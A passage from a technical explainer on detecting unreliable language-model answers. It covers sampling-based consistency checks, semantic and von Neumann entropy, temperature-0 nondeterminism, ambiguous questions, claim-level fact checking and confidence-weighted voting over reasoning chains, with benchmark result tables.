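These variants treat missing information differently. Suppose a true detail appears in 8 of the 20 samples and the other 12 leave it out. The prompt variant would give it a score of about 0.6, as though most samples disagreed, because a passage that omits a fact doesn't support it. The NLI variant looks for contradiction, so it is better suited to measuring whether the samples disagree. But it ignores the "neutral" category, so it divides the probability between entailment and contradiction even when a sample doesn't mention the detail.

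The test data were 1,908 sentences from 238 biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators labelled only 27% of the sentences accurate. As a baseline, the researchers used GPT-3's own token probabilities to detect the false sentences. This method scored 83.2 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged sentences that are false as the flagging threshold changes. Random flagging would score 73.0 because 73% of the sentences were false.

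Manakul and colleagues report considerably higher scores for SelfCheckGPT than for methods based on token probabilities. They also found that using a different model, LLaMA, to estimate GPT-3's token probabilities worked noticeably worse than using GPT-3's own. A user whose API returns only text is therefore better off comparing samples than scoring the answer with a substitute model.

### Measuring degrees of similarity

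Clustering treats two answers as either the same or different. Graded measures represent their similarity as a number, so a small change in wording doesn't cause a jump in the score.

The simplest approach treats the answers as points in a graph, with stronger connections between more similar answers. The average connection strength measures how closely the answers match. The degree-of-uncertainty score, which beat semantic entropy in Hu and colleagues' trivia test, works this way.

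Another approach, von Neumann entropy, starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of answers, where each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. The program divides every entry by the number of answers so that the table's eigenvalues, which describe how the similarities are spread over independent directions, add up to 1. It then puts the eigenvalues into the ordinary entropy formula.

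If similarities are 1 within each group of answers and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues equal each group's share of the answers, and the method gives the same result as discrete semantic entropy. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The table compares this method with clustering at a threshold of 0.85.

| Similarity of two answers | Entropy with clustering | Von Neumann entropy |
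|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

As the similarity between answers falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the clustered score goes from its minimum to its maximum, while von Neumann entropy rises by 0.13 nats. Kernel language entropy, introduced by Nikitin and colleagues in 2024, also uses graded similarities, represented by a mathematical function called a kernel. Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy uses each answer's similarity to its closest neighbours.

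Von Neumann entropy can recover information that clustering loses. On GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750 on financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on reading amounts from handwritten cheques. But it reached only 0.538 on finance and law questions, and on GPT-4.1-mini its AUROC for the same financial summaries was 0.468. A graded measure still depends on the similarity model, which may give two sentences a similarity close to 1 when they differ only in an important detail, such as the year.

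### Estimating semantic entropy in one pass

Semantic entropy probes, developed by Kossen and colleagues in 2024, avoid repeated sampling when the model is in use. They rely on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, which may already contain information about whether its answers would vary.

To train a probe, a program samples several answers to each training question and calculates their semantic entropy as usual. It also saves a hidden state for each question, then learns a weight for each number in the hidden state so that the weighted sum predicts the semantic entropy. For a new question, the program needs only one pass through the network and a quick calculation.

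The probe learns to predict whether repeated answers disagree, not whether they are correct, so its training questions don't need known answers. This makes training data much easier to collect than for a detector trained on graded answers. The method requires access to hidden states, which rules out models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also reproduces its mistakes. If a model repeats a false answer in every training sample, the target value is 0, so the probe is trained to rate that question as safe. Liu describes a related method by Schuster and colleagues (2026) that trains a one-pass predictor on the differences in meaning among samples. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, although their predictor outperformed the sampled measure on four of seven models.

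### Combining agreement with token probabilities

Token probabilities can help when all the samples agree, because a model may repeat an answer without giving its tokens high probability. Disagreement can in turn reveal errors that look certain within any single answer. Pawar and colleagues tested several ways of using both:

- CoCoA, described earlier, multiplies the two signals together.
- TopK uses only token probabilities, but from every sample. It adds the average token entropy to the variance of the samples' average log probabilities.
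- Gated uses semantic entropy if there are several clusters. If there is only one, it uses a classifier trained on token probabilities from graded answers.
- Stacked trains one classifier on both kinds of signal and applies it to every question.

These are some of the AUROC values for GPT-5.4. The last row is a simple average.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
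|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.713 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.611 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.516 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.678 |
| Long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
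| Average | 0.550 | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.679 |

CoCoA beat semantic entropy on every dataset, by 0.05 to 0.27. TopK had the highest average, even though the API returned only one candidate token at each position. With only one candidate, TopK's entropy term was zero, so its score measured only how much the average log probability varied between samples. More candidates sometimes helped when an API returned them. Using three instead of one raised TopK's AUROC on the finance and law questions from 0.621 to 0.721.

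Across all four models, Stacked was the most dependable method. It was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and within 0.05 of the best in 20. Semantic or graded measures alone led in only one combination. On every dataset, however, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method.

Gated did worse than chance on two of the GPT-5.4 datasets, with AUROCs of 0.409 and 0.435. One possible reason is that it ranks scores from two different scales together. A 9-to-1 split among samples has a semantic entropy of 0.33, so it would rank as safer than a unanimous answer with a 0.5 probability of error from the classifier.

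Combining the two measures can't flag errors that look safe on both. Depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers with only one cluster also had a lower TopK score than the median correct answer, so they looked safe on both measures.

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) claims a larger gain from combining more signals. Its detector uses 31 features, including semantic entropy, token probabilities, and whether the answer changes when the model reasons first or receives a reworded question. On answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for a method similar to SelfCheckGPT.

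The gain may not carry over to other applications. Bera and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its embedding was close enough to the reference answer's, which can mislabel a correct answer that is worded differently or a wrong answer that differs in a single detail. When they trained and tested the detector separately on each of the seven datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.541 to 0.751, always below the combined result. Having less training data may account for part of the drop. But the share of wrong answers also varied from 27% to 85% between datasets, so some of the combined detector's accuracy may have come from identifying which dataset a question belonged to.

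## Finding out why the answers vary

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the cause may be the server's arithmetic, random sampling, the wording of the prompt, an ambiguous question or missing knowledge. Each cause calls for a different fix. For example, looking up the answer helps if the model doesn't know it, but not if the user forgot to say which of two things they meant.

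*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of variation into the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process. API users can't inspect most of these, but they can vary one thing at a time and see how the answers change.

| Test | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the same prompt at temperature 0 | The answer changes | Server-side variation, acting on a near tie between tokens |
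| 2. Repeat it at the working temperature | The answer was stable at 0 but varies now | The model gives several answers a substantial probability |
| 3. Reword the prompt | Each wording gets its own consistent answer | The answer depends on irrelevant wording |
| 4. Reorder the options | The choice follows the position, not the content | The answer depends on the order |
| 5. Clarify the question | The answers now agree | The question was ambiguous |
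| | The answers still differ | Missing knowledge, or several correct answers |

The last three tests are worth running even if the first two find no disagreement, because a model can give the same answer repeatedly but change it after a trivial change to the prompt. If a model's temperature is fixed, as it is for GPT-6 Astra, users have to start with the second test. An answer can pass all five tests and still be wrong if the model makes the same error consistently.

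### Variation at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should return the same text on every run, but hosted models often return different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the differences to rounding.

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

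A language model's logits come from sums with thousands of terms. How the chip divides this work among its cores depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy without splitting any of them. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then combine their subtotals, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

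The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user controls only their own. He argues that the variation in ordinary text generation doesn't come from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought, because ordinary generation doesn't use the operations whose results depend on that timing.

He tested the effect by asking Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. There were 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 replies gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

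Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A program that compares exact text would report a disagreement that doesn't matter, so this test should compare only the part of the reply that answers the question.

He then replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slows generation. On a smaller model on one GPU, it increased the time to generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after an improvement to one component, though he had made little effort to optimise the speed. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so API customers depend on the provider to apply it.

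Rounding can change a greedy choice only when two tokens are almost tied. For example, if rounding shifts the gap between the two leading logits by 0.01 and those tokens share all the probability, it can reverse their order only when the split is closer than 50.25% to 49.75%. A short factual answer that changes at temperature 0 is therefore worth checking, because the model gave nearly equal probability to two tokens where the answers diverged.

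Agreement at temperature 0 is much weaker evidence, because greedy decoding hides any doubt short of a near tie.

The second test shows that kind of doubt. At temperature 1, the same rounding shift would change a probability only from 0.700 to about 0.702, so nearly all the variation comes from sampling. If the answers vary as much at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, a gateway may have dropped the temperature setting.

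### Changing the wording and the order of options

Resampling shows only how answers vary for one wording of a prompt. As Ou and colleagues note, a paraphrase can change the token probabilities and lead to a different answer, even with the same weights and decoding settings. A model can therefore give the same answer in every sample even when that answer depends on an arbitrary choice of wording.

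Suppose a program asks a model what year a bridge opened, using five wordings of the question and sampling four answers to each. Three wordings produce 1912 every time, and the other two produce 1915 every time. A user who tried only one wording would see 100% agreement, but only 60% of the 20 samples agree on 1912.

The program can measure the effect of the wording in nats:

effect of wording = entropy of all the answers together − average entropy within each wording

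Here all the answers together have an entropy of 0.67 nats and the answers within each wording have an entropy of 0, so the wording accounts for all the variation. If each wording had produced a similar mixture of both years, the difference between the two entropies would be close to 0, and resampling a single wording would have revealed the uncertainty. The paraphrases must keep every name, date and unit, or the program will be comparing answers to different questions.

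The order of multiple-choice options can have the same effect. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. The program then has to convert each letter back into the option it stood for. A model that always chose the first option would answer "A" in all four rotations but choose each option once, a bias that repeating the question in a single order would not reveal.

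### Survey answers and grades

Researchers often give language models opinion surveys to find out which country's values the models reflect. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the results depend on the format of the survey. They gave 180 questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models of that period at temperature 0. They then reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number.

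Both changes significantly altered every model's answers. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between people's answers in the 15 countries surveyed, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who used only one format could therefore have matched a model to a country because of an arbitrary layout choice.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When all four options expressed a preference between two countries, the model appeared to rank the countries. When they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The ranking therefore depended on a forced choice. This doesn't prove that the model treats all nationalities equally, because post-training may have taught it to choose a neutral option when there is one.

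Similar problems affect models that grade text. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and collected 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. They asked the five models to judge the letters, then changed task details that they thought shouldn't affect the preference.

| Change to the grading task | Range of effect sizes | Dimensions with p < 0.01 |
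|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters, or rating each one separately | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| A scale with four, five or six points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Acting as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or only the rating | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The effect sizes aren't fully comparable between rows, because Khan and colleagues used one formula for changes with two versions and another for those with three. Some of the differences also aren't arbitrary, since writing out reasons could lead a model to a better judgement, and a career coach might reasonably look for different qualities from a hiring manager. Changing the number of points on the scale is a cleaner test for arbitrary differences, and it had small but statistically significant effects on four dimensions.

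Anyone who uses a model to compare two answers should run each comparison with the answers in both orders. If the winner changes with the order, the program should record a tie or send the pair to a person. Repeating the comparison ten times in one order can't show whether the order affects the result.

### Clarifying an ambiguous question

If the wording and order don't explain why the answers differ, the question may have more than one reasonable reading. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a question about the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. Granite is the most common in the continental crust, while mafic rocks (dark rocks such as basalt) dominate the oceanic crust.

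To test for ambiguity, a person or a model lists the possible readings, rewrites the question for each one, and samples again. The table shows invented results for two models, with ten samples per question.

| Question | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Most common rock in Earth's crust | 5 granite, 5 mafic | 5 granite, 5 mafic |
| Most common rock in the continental crust | 10 granite | 5 granite, 5 mafic |
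| Most common rock in the oceanic crust | 10 mafic | 5 granite, 5 mafic |

The two models are indistinguishable on the original question. Model X answers consistently once the question is clear, so a program should ask the user which crust they meant. Model Y's answers still vary, so the program should look up the answer or decline to give one. The clarification must narrow the question without hinting at the answer, because a hint could make Model Y's answers consistent too.

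The entropy calculation used for wordings also works here. For Model X, the answers to the two clarified questions have a combined entropy of 0.69 nats but an entropy of 0 within each question, so all the variation comes from how the original question is interpreted. For Model Y, both entropies are 0.69 nats, so none of the variation comes from the interpretation.

The result depends on which model answers, though, even for the same question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) compared larger and smaller models on AmbigQA, giving each the same questions and clarifications. Ambiguity estimates based on the smaller models' answers were worse at identifying ambiguous questions, with AUROC gaps of up to 0.042. Methods that used only the clarifications, without answering them, often performed best. A program can therefore check for ambiguity before it samples any answers.

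This check is also useful when the answers agree, because models tend to choose one reading and stick to it. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) removed essential context from 539 questions so that no one could answer them without more information. The models they tested almost never asked for it. Uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on clear questions that the models got wrong, so a program looking for disagreement would have missed many of them.

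### Why the spread cannot identify the cause

Some questions have several correct answers even when their meaning is clear. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", to which heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers. They divide a model's total uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ∥ p)

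Here p* is the true distribution of correct answers and p is the model's distribution. H(p*) is the entropy of the correct answers, which no amount of knowledge can remove. The second term, KL(p* ∥ p) = Σ p* ln(p*/p), measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is 0 when the two match, and Tomov and colleagues use it as their measure of missing knowledge.

Suppose a model gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each, which matches the true distribution. The model's entropy is 1.10 nats, but its missing knowledge is 0. Now suppose it spreads its probability equally over three candidates for someone's birthplace, only one of which is correct. Its entropy is again 1.10 nats, but its missing knowledge is now −ln(1/3), or 1.10 nats.

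Any score calculated only from the model's distribution would be the same for both questions. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any distribution a model produces over K answers, there is one possible truth for which the model's missing knowledge is 0 and another for which it is at least ln K. More samples would give a better estimate of the distribution, but they wouldn't show which truth applies.

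### Putting an earlier answer in the prompt

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting to get around this problem. As Tomov and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that a model that has learned the correct answer is less likely to change it when the prompt contains a wrong one. A program adds an answer to the prompt, repeats the question, and measures how much the new answer depends on the added one.

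The score is the mutual information between the answers, which is 0 if they are independent:

I = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability of getting answer a and then answer b. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives each one half the time when the prompt contains no earlier answer. If adding an earlier answer to the prompt doesn't change this, every pair has a probability of 0.25 and the score is 0, which suggests that both answers are acceptable. If the model repeats the earlier answer 90% of the time, the two matching pairs have a probability of 0.45 each and the other two have 0.05 each. The score is then 0.37 nats, which suggests that the model lacks the information to answer.

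Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that the method assumes context doesn't affect uncertainty that comes from the question itself. That assumption can easily fail when, for example, a model asked to name a prime number avoids repeating the 7 already in the prompt. Its answers would then depend on one another even though it knows many primes. Tomov and colleagues also consider the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when the prompt conflicts with what they have learned.

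They tested it alongside other scores on three sets of questions. TriviaQA questions have one correct answer. For the other two sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, they estimated the true distribution of answers from how often English Wikipedia mentions each fact. The table shows how often each score correctly identified which of two questions the model knew less about. Chance is 0.5, and the figures are averages over six versions of three open models.

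| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the most likely answer found | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Iterative prompting was designed for questions with several correct answers, but it scored almost the same as semantic entropy on both sets of such questions. On the questions with the widest range of correct answers, many scores ranked the models' knowledge worse than chance. Comparing the answers of three different models didn't help either, and scored 0.50 or 0.51 on MAQA*.

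These figures probably overstate the problem for someone who needs only one correct answer. Suppose a model gives "heat" a probability of 0.98 on the fire triangle question and the other two components 0.01 each. With the true probabilities estimated from Wikipedia, its missing knowledge would be 1.91 nats, even though nearly every answer it gives is correct. This case is common because the instruction-tuned models barely varied their answers on most questions, including those with several correct answers.

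Goloburda and colleagues measured whether the delivered answer was correct and still found a substantial drop. They compared 16 scores on five models by rejecting the answers each score rated most uncertain first and measuring how much the accuracy of the rest improved. A result of 1 means the answers were rejected in the ideal order, and 0 means the order was no better than random.

| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
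|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| CoCoA, using token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

The scores remained useful in every column, but less useful than on ordinary trivia. When a question has several correct answers, the model spreads probability across them, which causes false alarms. Underspecified questions cause missed warnings because the model settles on one reading. Lowering the threshold to catch more of them would therefore produce more false alarms on questions with several correct answers. An earlier test, *MAQA* (2024), also found that multiple correct answers hurt detection more than ambiguous wording did.

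Knowing which questions are ambiguous makes the scores more useful. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, which improved some scores by more than 0.10 on the same scale from random to ideal. But semantic entropy was almost useless for finding the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, with an AUROC of 0.54 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier using the model's hidden states reached 0.73. About 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard test, are also ambiguous.

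### Tasks where variation is wanted

For some requests, such as naming a desert animal, different answers are a sign that the model is working properly. For these requests, a program should check whether each answer meets the request instead of measuring how much the answers vary. For example, it can ask in a separate prompt whether the animal lives in the desert.

Stories and poems can also vary in many acceptable ways, but some of their claims may still need to be accurate. Two poems about the Battle of Hastings can differ in every line, but if they give the year, it should be 1066. A program can extract such claims and test them separately while ignoring differences in style and plot.

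When a model is asked for random numbers, repeated answers are the warning sign. If it picks whole numbers from 1 to 100 fairly, each has a probability of 1% and the entropy is 4.61 nats, the maximum. Some repetition is normal, since ten fair draws include at least one repeated number 37% of the time. But if seven of the ten numbers are the same, the model is not choosing evenly. An ordinary random number generator is a better source of fair draws.

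## Checking long answers and reasoning chains

A biography or report can make dozens of separate statements, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which ones to check. Most of the tokens in the text affect only the wording or the order of topics, so a false date barely changes an average over all of them.

A single verdict on a long text isn't very informative, even when it is accurate. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is only about 36%. Most such biographies would therefore deserve a warning, but the reader still wouldn't know which claims to check.

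Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, tested how well whole-answer scores work on biographies. They compared each score with factuality, the share of a text's claims that an automatic fact-checker found supported. For three open models, the correlation between factuality and an uncertainty score based on sequence probability was between −0.17 and −0.29. A useful uncertainty score would have a correlation much closer to −1.

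### Checking one claim at a time

The alternative is to score each claim separately:

1. A model splits the answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact. "She was born in Leeds in 1920" becomes one claim about the place and another about the year. Names should replace pronouns so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. The program tests each claim. If it has token probabilities, it finds the claim's words in the original text and scores those. If it has only text, it checks the claim against fresh answers or turns it into a short question.
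3. The program compares each score with a threshold and highlights the claims that fail.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to do the splitting and could not match about 5% of one model's claims back to its text. Claims can also share words, and their program leaves a word unmarked if it belongs to both a reliable claim and an unreliable one.

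### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues identify three reasons why a model may spread its probability over several next words: uncertainty about which kind of fact to mention next, about which synonym to use, and about what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact itself is a reason to doubt the claim.

Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is meant to remove the other two. At each word, the program substitutes each of the model's ten most probable alternatives into the claim, and an entailment model compares the new version with the original. If the new version entails the original, the program treats the alternative as another wording. If it contradicts the original, the program treats the alternative as a conflicting claim. If the two are unrelated, the program ignores the alternative.

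CCP = (probability of words with the same meaning) / (probability of words with the same meaning or a contradictory one)

For illustration, suppose a model writes "In 1912 she became a doctor", with these probabilities for the last word:

| Word | Probability | Comparison with "doctor" | Counts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.30 | Same meaning | Top and bottom |
| physician | 0.18 | Same meaning | Top and bottom |
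| lawyer | 0.12 | Contradiction | Bottom only |
| mother | 0.25 | Unrelated | Neither |
| citizen | 0.15 | Unrelated | Neither |

"Doctor" has a probability of only 0.30, but its CCP is 0.48 / 0.60, or 0.80. If "lawyer" had a probability of 0.48 and the two unrelated words shared the remaining 0.04, "doctor" would still have a probability of 0.30, but its CCP would fall to 0.50.

The program sets the CCP of function words such as "the" to 1, multiplies the values for all the words in a claim, and subtracts the product from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty.

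Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. An automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia labelled the claims. The table compares CCP with the best of four other scores, which were sequence probability, perplexity, the highest token entropy and P(True).

| Model | AUROC of CCP | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
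| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 |

These are modest results for old models, and the fact-checker's labels were unreliable, agreeing with human annotators on only 77% of claims. On 100 of Vicuna's claims that people had labelled, CCP reached 0.78, the best other score 0.69, and the fact-checker 0.72. A sample of 100 is too small to show that CCP is better than looking claims up.

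CCP added only 8% to the running time, or 3% with a smaller entailment model, excluding the time needed to split the text into claims. It needs a list of alternatives at every word, but OpenAI's interface returned only five for GPT-3.5-turbo, which may have contributed to the low score. In a separate test, cutting the list from ten to five lowered the AUROC by 0.02.

### Testing claims against fresh samples

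Zhang and colleagues' method, LUQ, needs only text. It generates several answers to the same question and uses an entailment model to check how well each sentence of one answer is supported by each of the others. In one of their examples, a model's answers about Ramesses IV mostly agree that he was the third pharaoh of the 20th Dynasty but give different dates for his reign, so the dates are the part to check.

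LUQ averages these support scores over all the sentences and answers to produce one uncertainty score for the question. To flag individual sentences, a program can instead use each sentence's average support across the fresh samples. If one sentence averages 0.94 and another 0.30, their combined average of 0.62 doesn't show that only the second looks doubtful.

The table shows the correlation of four uncertainty scores with factuality. SelfCheckGPT here is the variant that uses an entailment model.

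| Model | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | LUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-Chat | −0.207 | −0.558 | −0.703 | −0.738 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.168 | −0.505 | −0.756 | −0.776 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.285 | −0.586 | −0.668 | −0.718 |

Most of the improvement comes from checking individual sentences, which SelfCheckGPT already did. LUQ's correlation was weaker for GPT-4, at −0.60. GPT-4 declined many questions about obscure people, and its remaining biographies were mostly accurate, which left less variation in accuracy to correlate with any score.

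Two variants did consistently better than the original LUQ. The first checks atomic claims instead of sentences, and the second compares each sentence with every sentence in the other answer and keeps the best match.

The number of comparisons grows quickly. With eleven answers of ten sentences each, the original LUQ makes 1,100 entailment checks, while checking only the answer the user receives takes 100.

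*IUQ* (2026) reports that models sometimes invent facts to keep a long answer consistent, which makes it harder to check claims in context. For instance, once a biography has falsely placed someone's childhood in Vienna, "Austrian" becomes highly probable, even if the model's answer to a direct question about the person's nationality would have been uncertain. CCP would probably rate "Austrian" as safe because its probabilities depend on the earlier text.

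To avoid this, *IUQ* uses a second model to turn each claim into a short question, then asks each question separately, much as OATML did in its biography experiment. If the question repeats the false detail about Vienna, the same problem will return.

### Why the answer after a reasoning chain looks certain

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the tokens of the final answer mostly copy the conclusion of that reasoning, so their probability is often close to 1 whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

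The probability of an answer to a question is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

The log probabilities of the final tokens give only the last factor, and only for the one chain the model wrote. In the earlier arithmetic example, the chains split 60–40 between 12 and 15, and the model gave each chain's conclusion a probability of 0.99. If the remaining 0.01 goes to the other number, the entropy of the answer is 0.67 nats across all chains but only 0.06 nats after any one chain. The choice of chain accounts for about 92% of the uncertainty.

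To reveal this, the program has to resample the whole chain, not just the final answer. Ten answers drawn after the same chain would all agree about 90% of the time, while ten complete runs, each with its own chain, would all agree about 0.6% of the time.

Averaging token probabilities over the chain doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, recorded token probabilities for 300 maths problems. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in the first reasoning step was at least 0.906 on every problem, yet the model got only 63% of the answers right. Zhao generated the chains at a temperature of 0.1, which favours probable tokens, but a user who relied on these averages would still have trusted many wrong answers.

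### DeepConf

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepConf, a method designed to improve majority voting over sampled reasoning chains. DeepConf checks for low-confidence passages within each chain, and gives less weight to chains that contain one or stops them early.

The confidence at each position is the average negative log probability of the k most probable tokens:

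C = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ

Unlike most scores in this field based on negative log probabilities, C is higher when the model is more confident. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very little, so their negative log probabilities are large and raise C. With three tokens, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a C of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

DeepConf averages C over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens. It can score a chain by its lowest window, by the lowest 10% of its windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens.

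In the offline version, the program finishes every chain, keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90%, and weights each vote by the chain's confidence. Fu and colleagues tested this with 512 chains per question. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.8% with one chain, 97.0% with an ordinary majority vote, and 99.9% when the program kept the 10% of chains with the most confident endings. The contest has 30 problems, so the gain over ordinary voting was less than one problem.

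The same filter lowered the model's score on HMMT 2025, another contest, from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident but wrong chains. Keeping 90% of the chains was safer and left the HMMT score unchanged, although it usually gave smaller gains.

The online version saves tokens as follows:

1. It completes 16 chains and records the lowest window in each.
2. It sets a threshold from these scores. The aggressive setting uses the level that only the top 10% of the chains reached, and the cautious setting uses the level that 90% reached.
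3. It generates more chains and stops any that fall below the threshold.
4. It stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 chains.

These are some results for the aggressive setting:

| Model and contest | Majority vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% |
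| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% |

The cautious setting saved 19% to 59% of tokens and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.6 percentage points. In both settings, some of the savings came from ending the vote early, because the majority-vote baseline always ran all 512 chains to completion.

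### Confidence or chain length?

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) argues that DeepConf's lowest-window score may mostly measure chain length. A longer chain has more windows, so its lowest window score tends to be lower even if the reasoning is no worse.

Mallappa sampled 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then compared correct and incorrect chains for the same problem. The AUROC values were:

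| Score | MATH500 (contest problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than chance. Mallappa also followed individual chains as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. On MATH500, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74 on average, but by only 0.15 when each chain's confidence values were shuffled. Real confidence drifts slowly, so even an average over a long window can fall, while shuffled values mostly cancel out.

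Stopping chains early didn't help either. With half the full compute, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule. On GSM8K, the methods differed by no more than 0.6 points.

These results don't refute those of Fu and colleagues, who used much larger models and harder problems. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both correct and incorrect answers to compare, and many chains were too short to fill one window. But chain length is easy to record, so anyone who tests a confidence score on reasoning should check that it predicts correctness better than length does.

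### Counting divergent tokens

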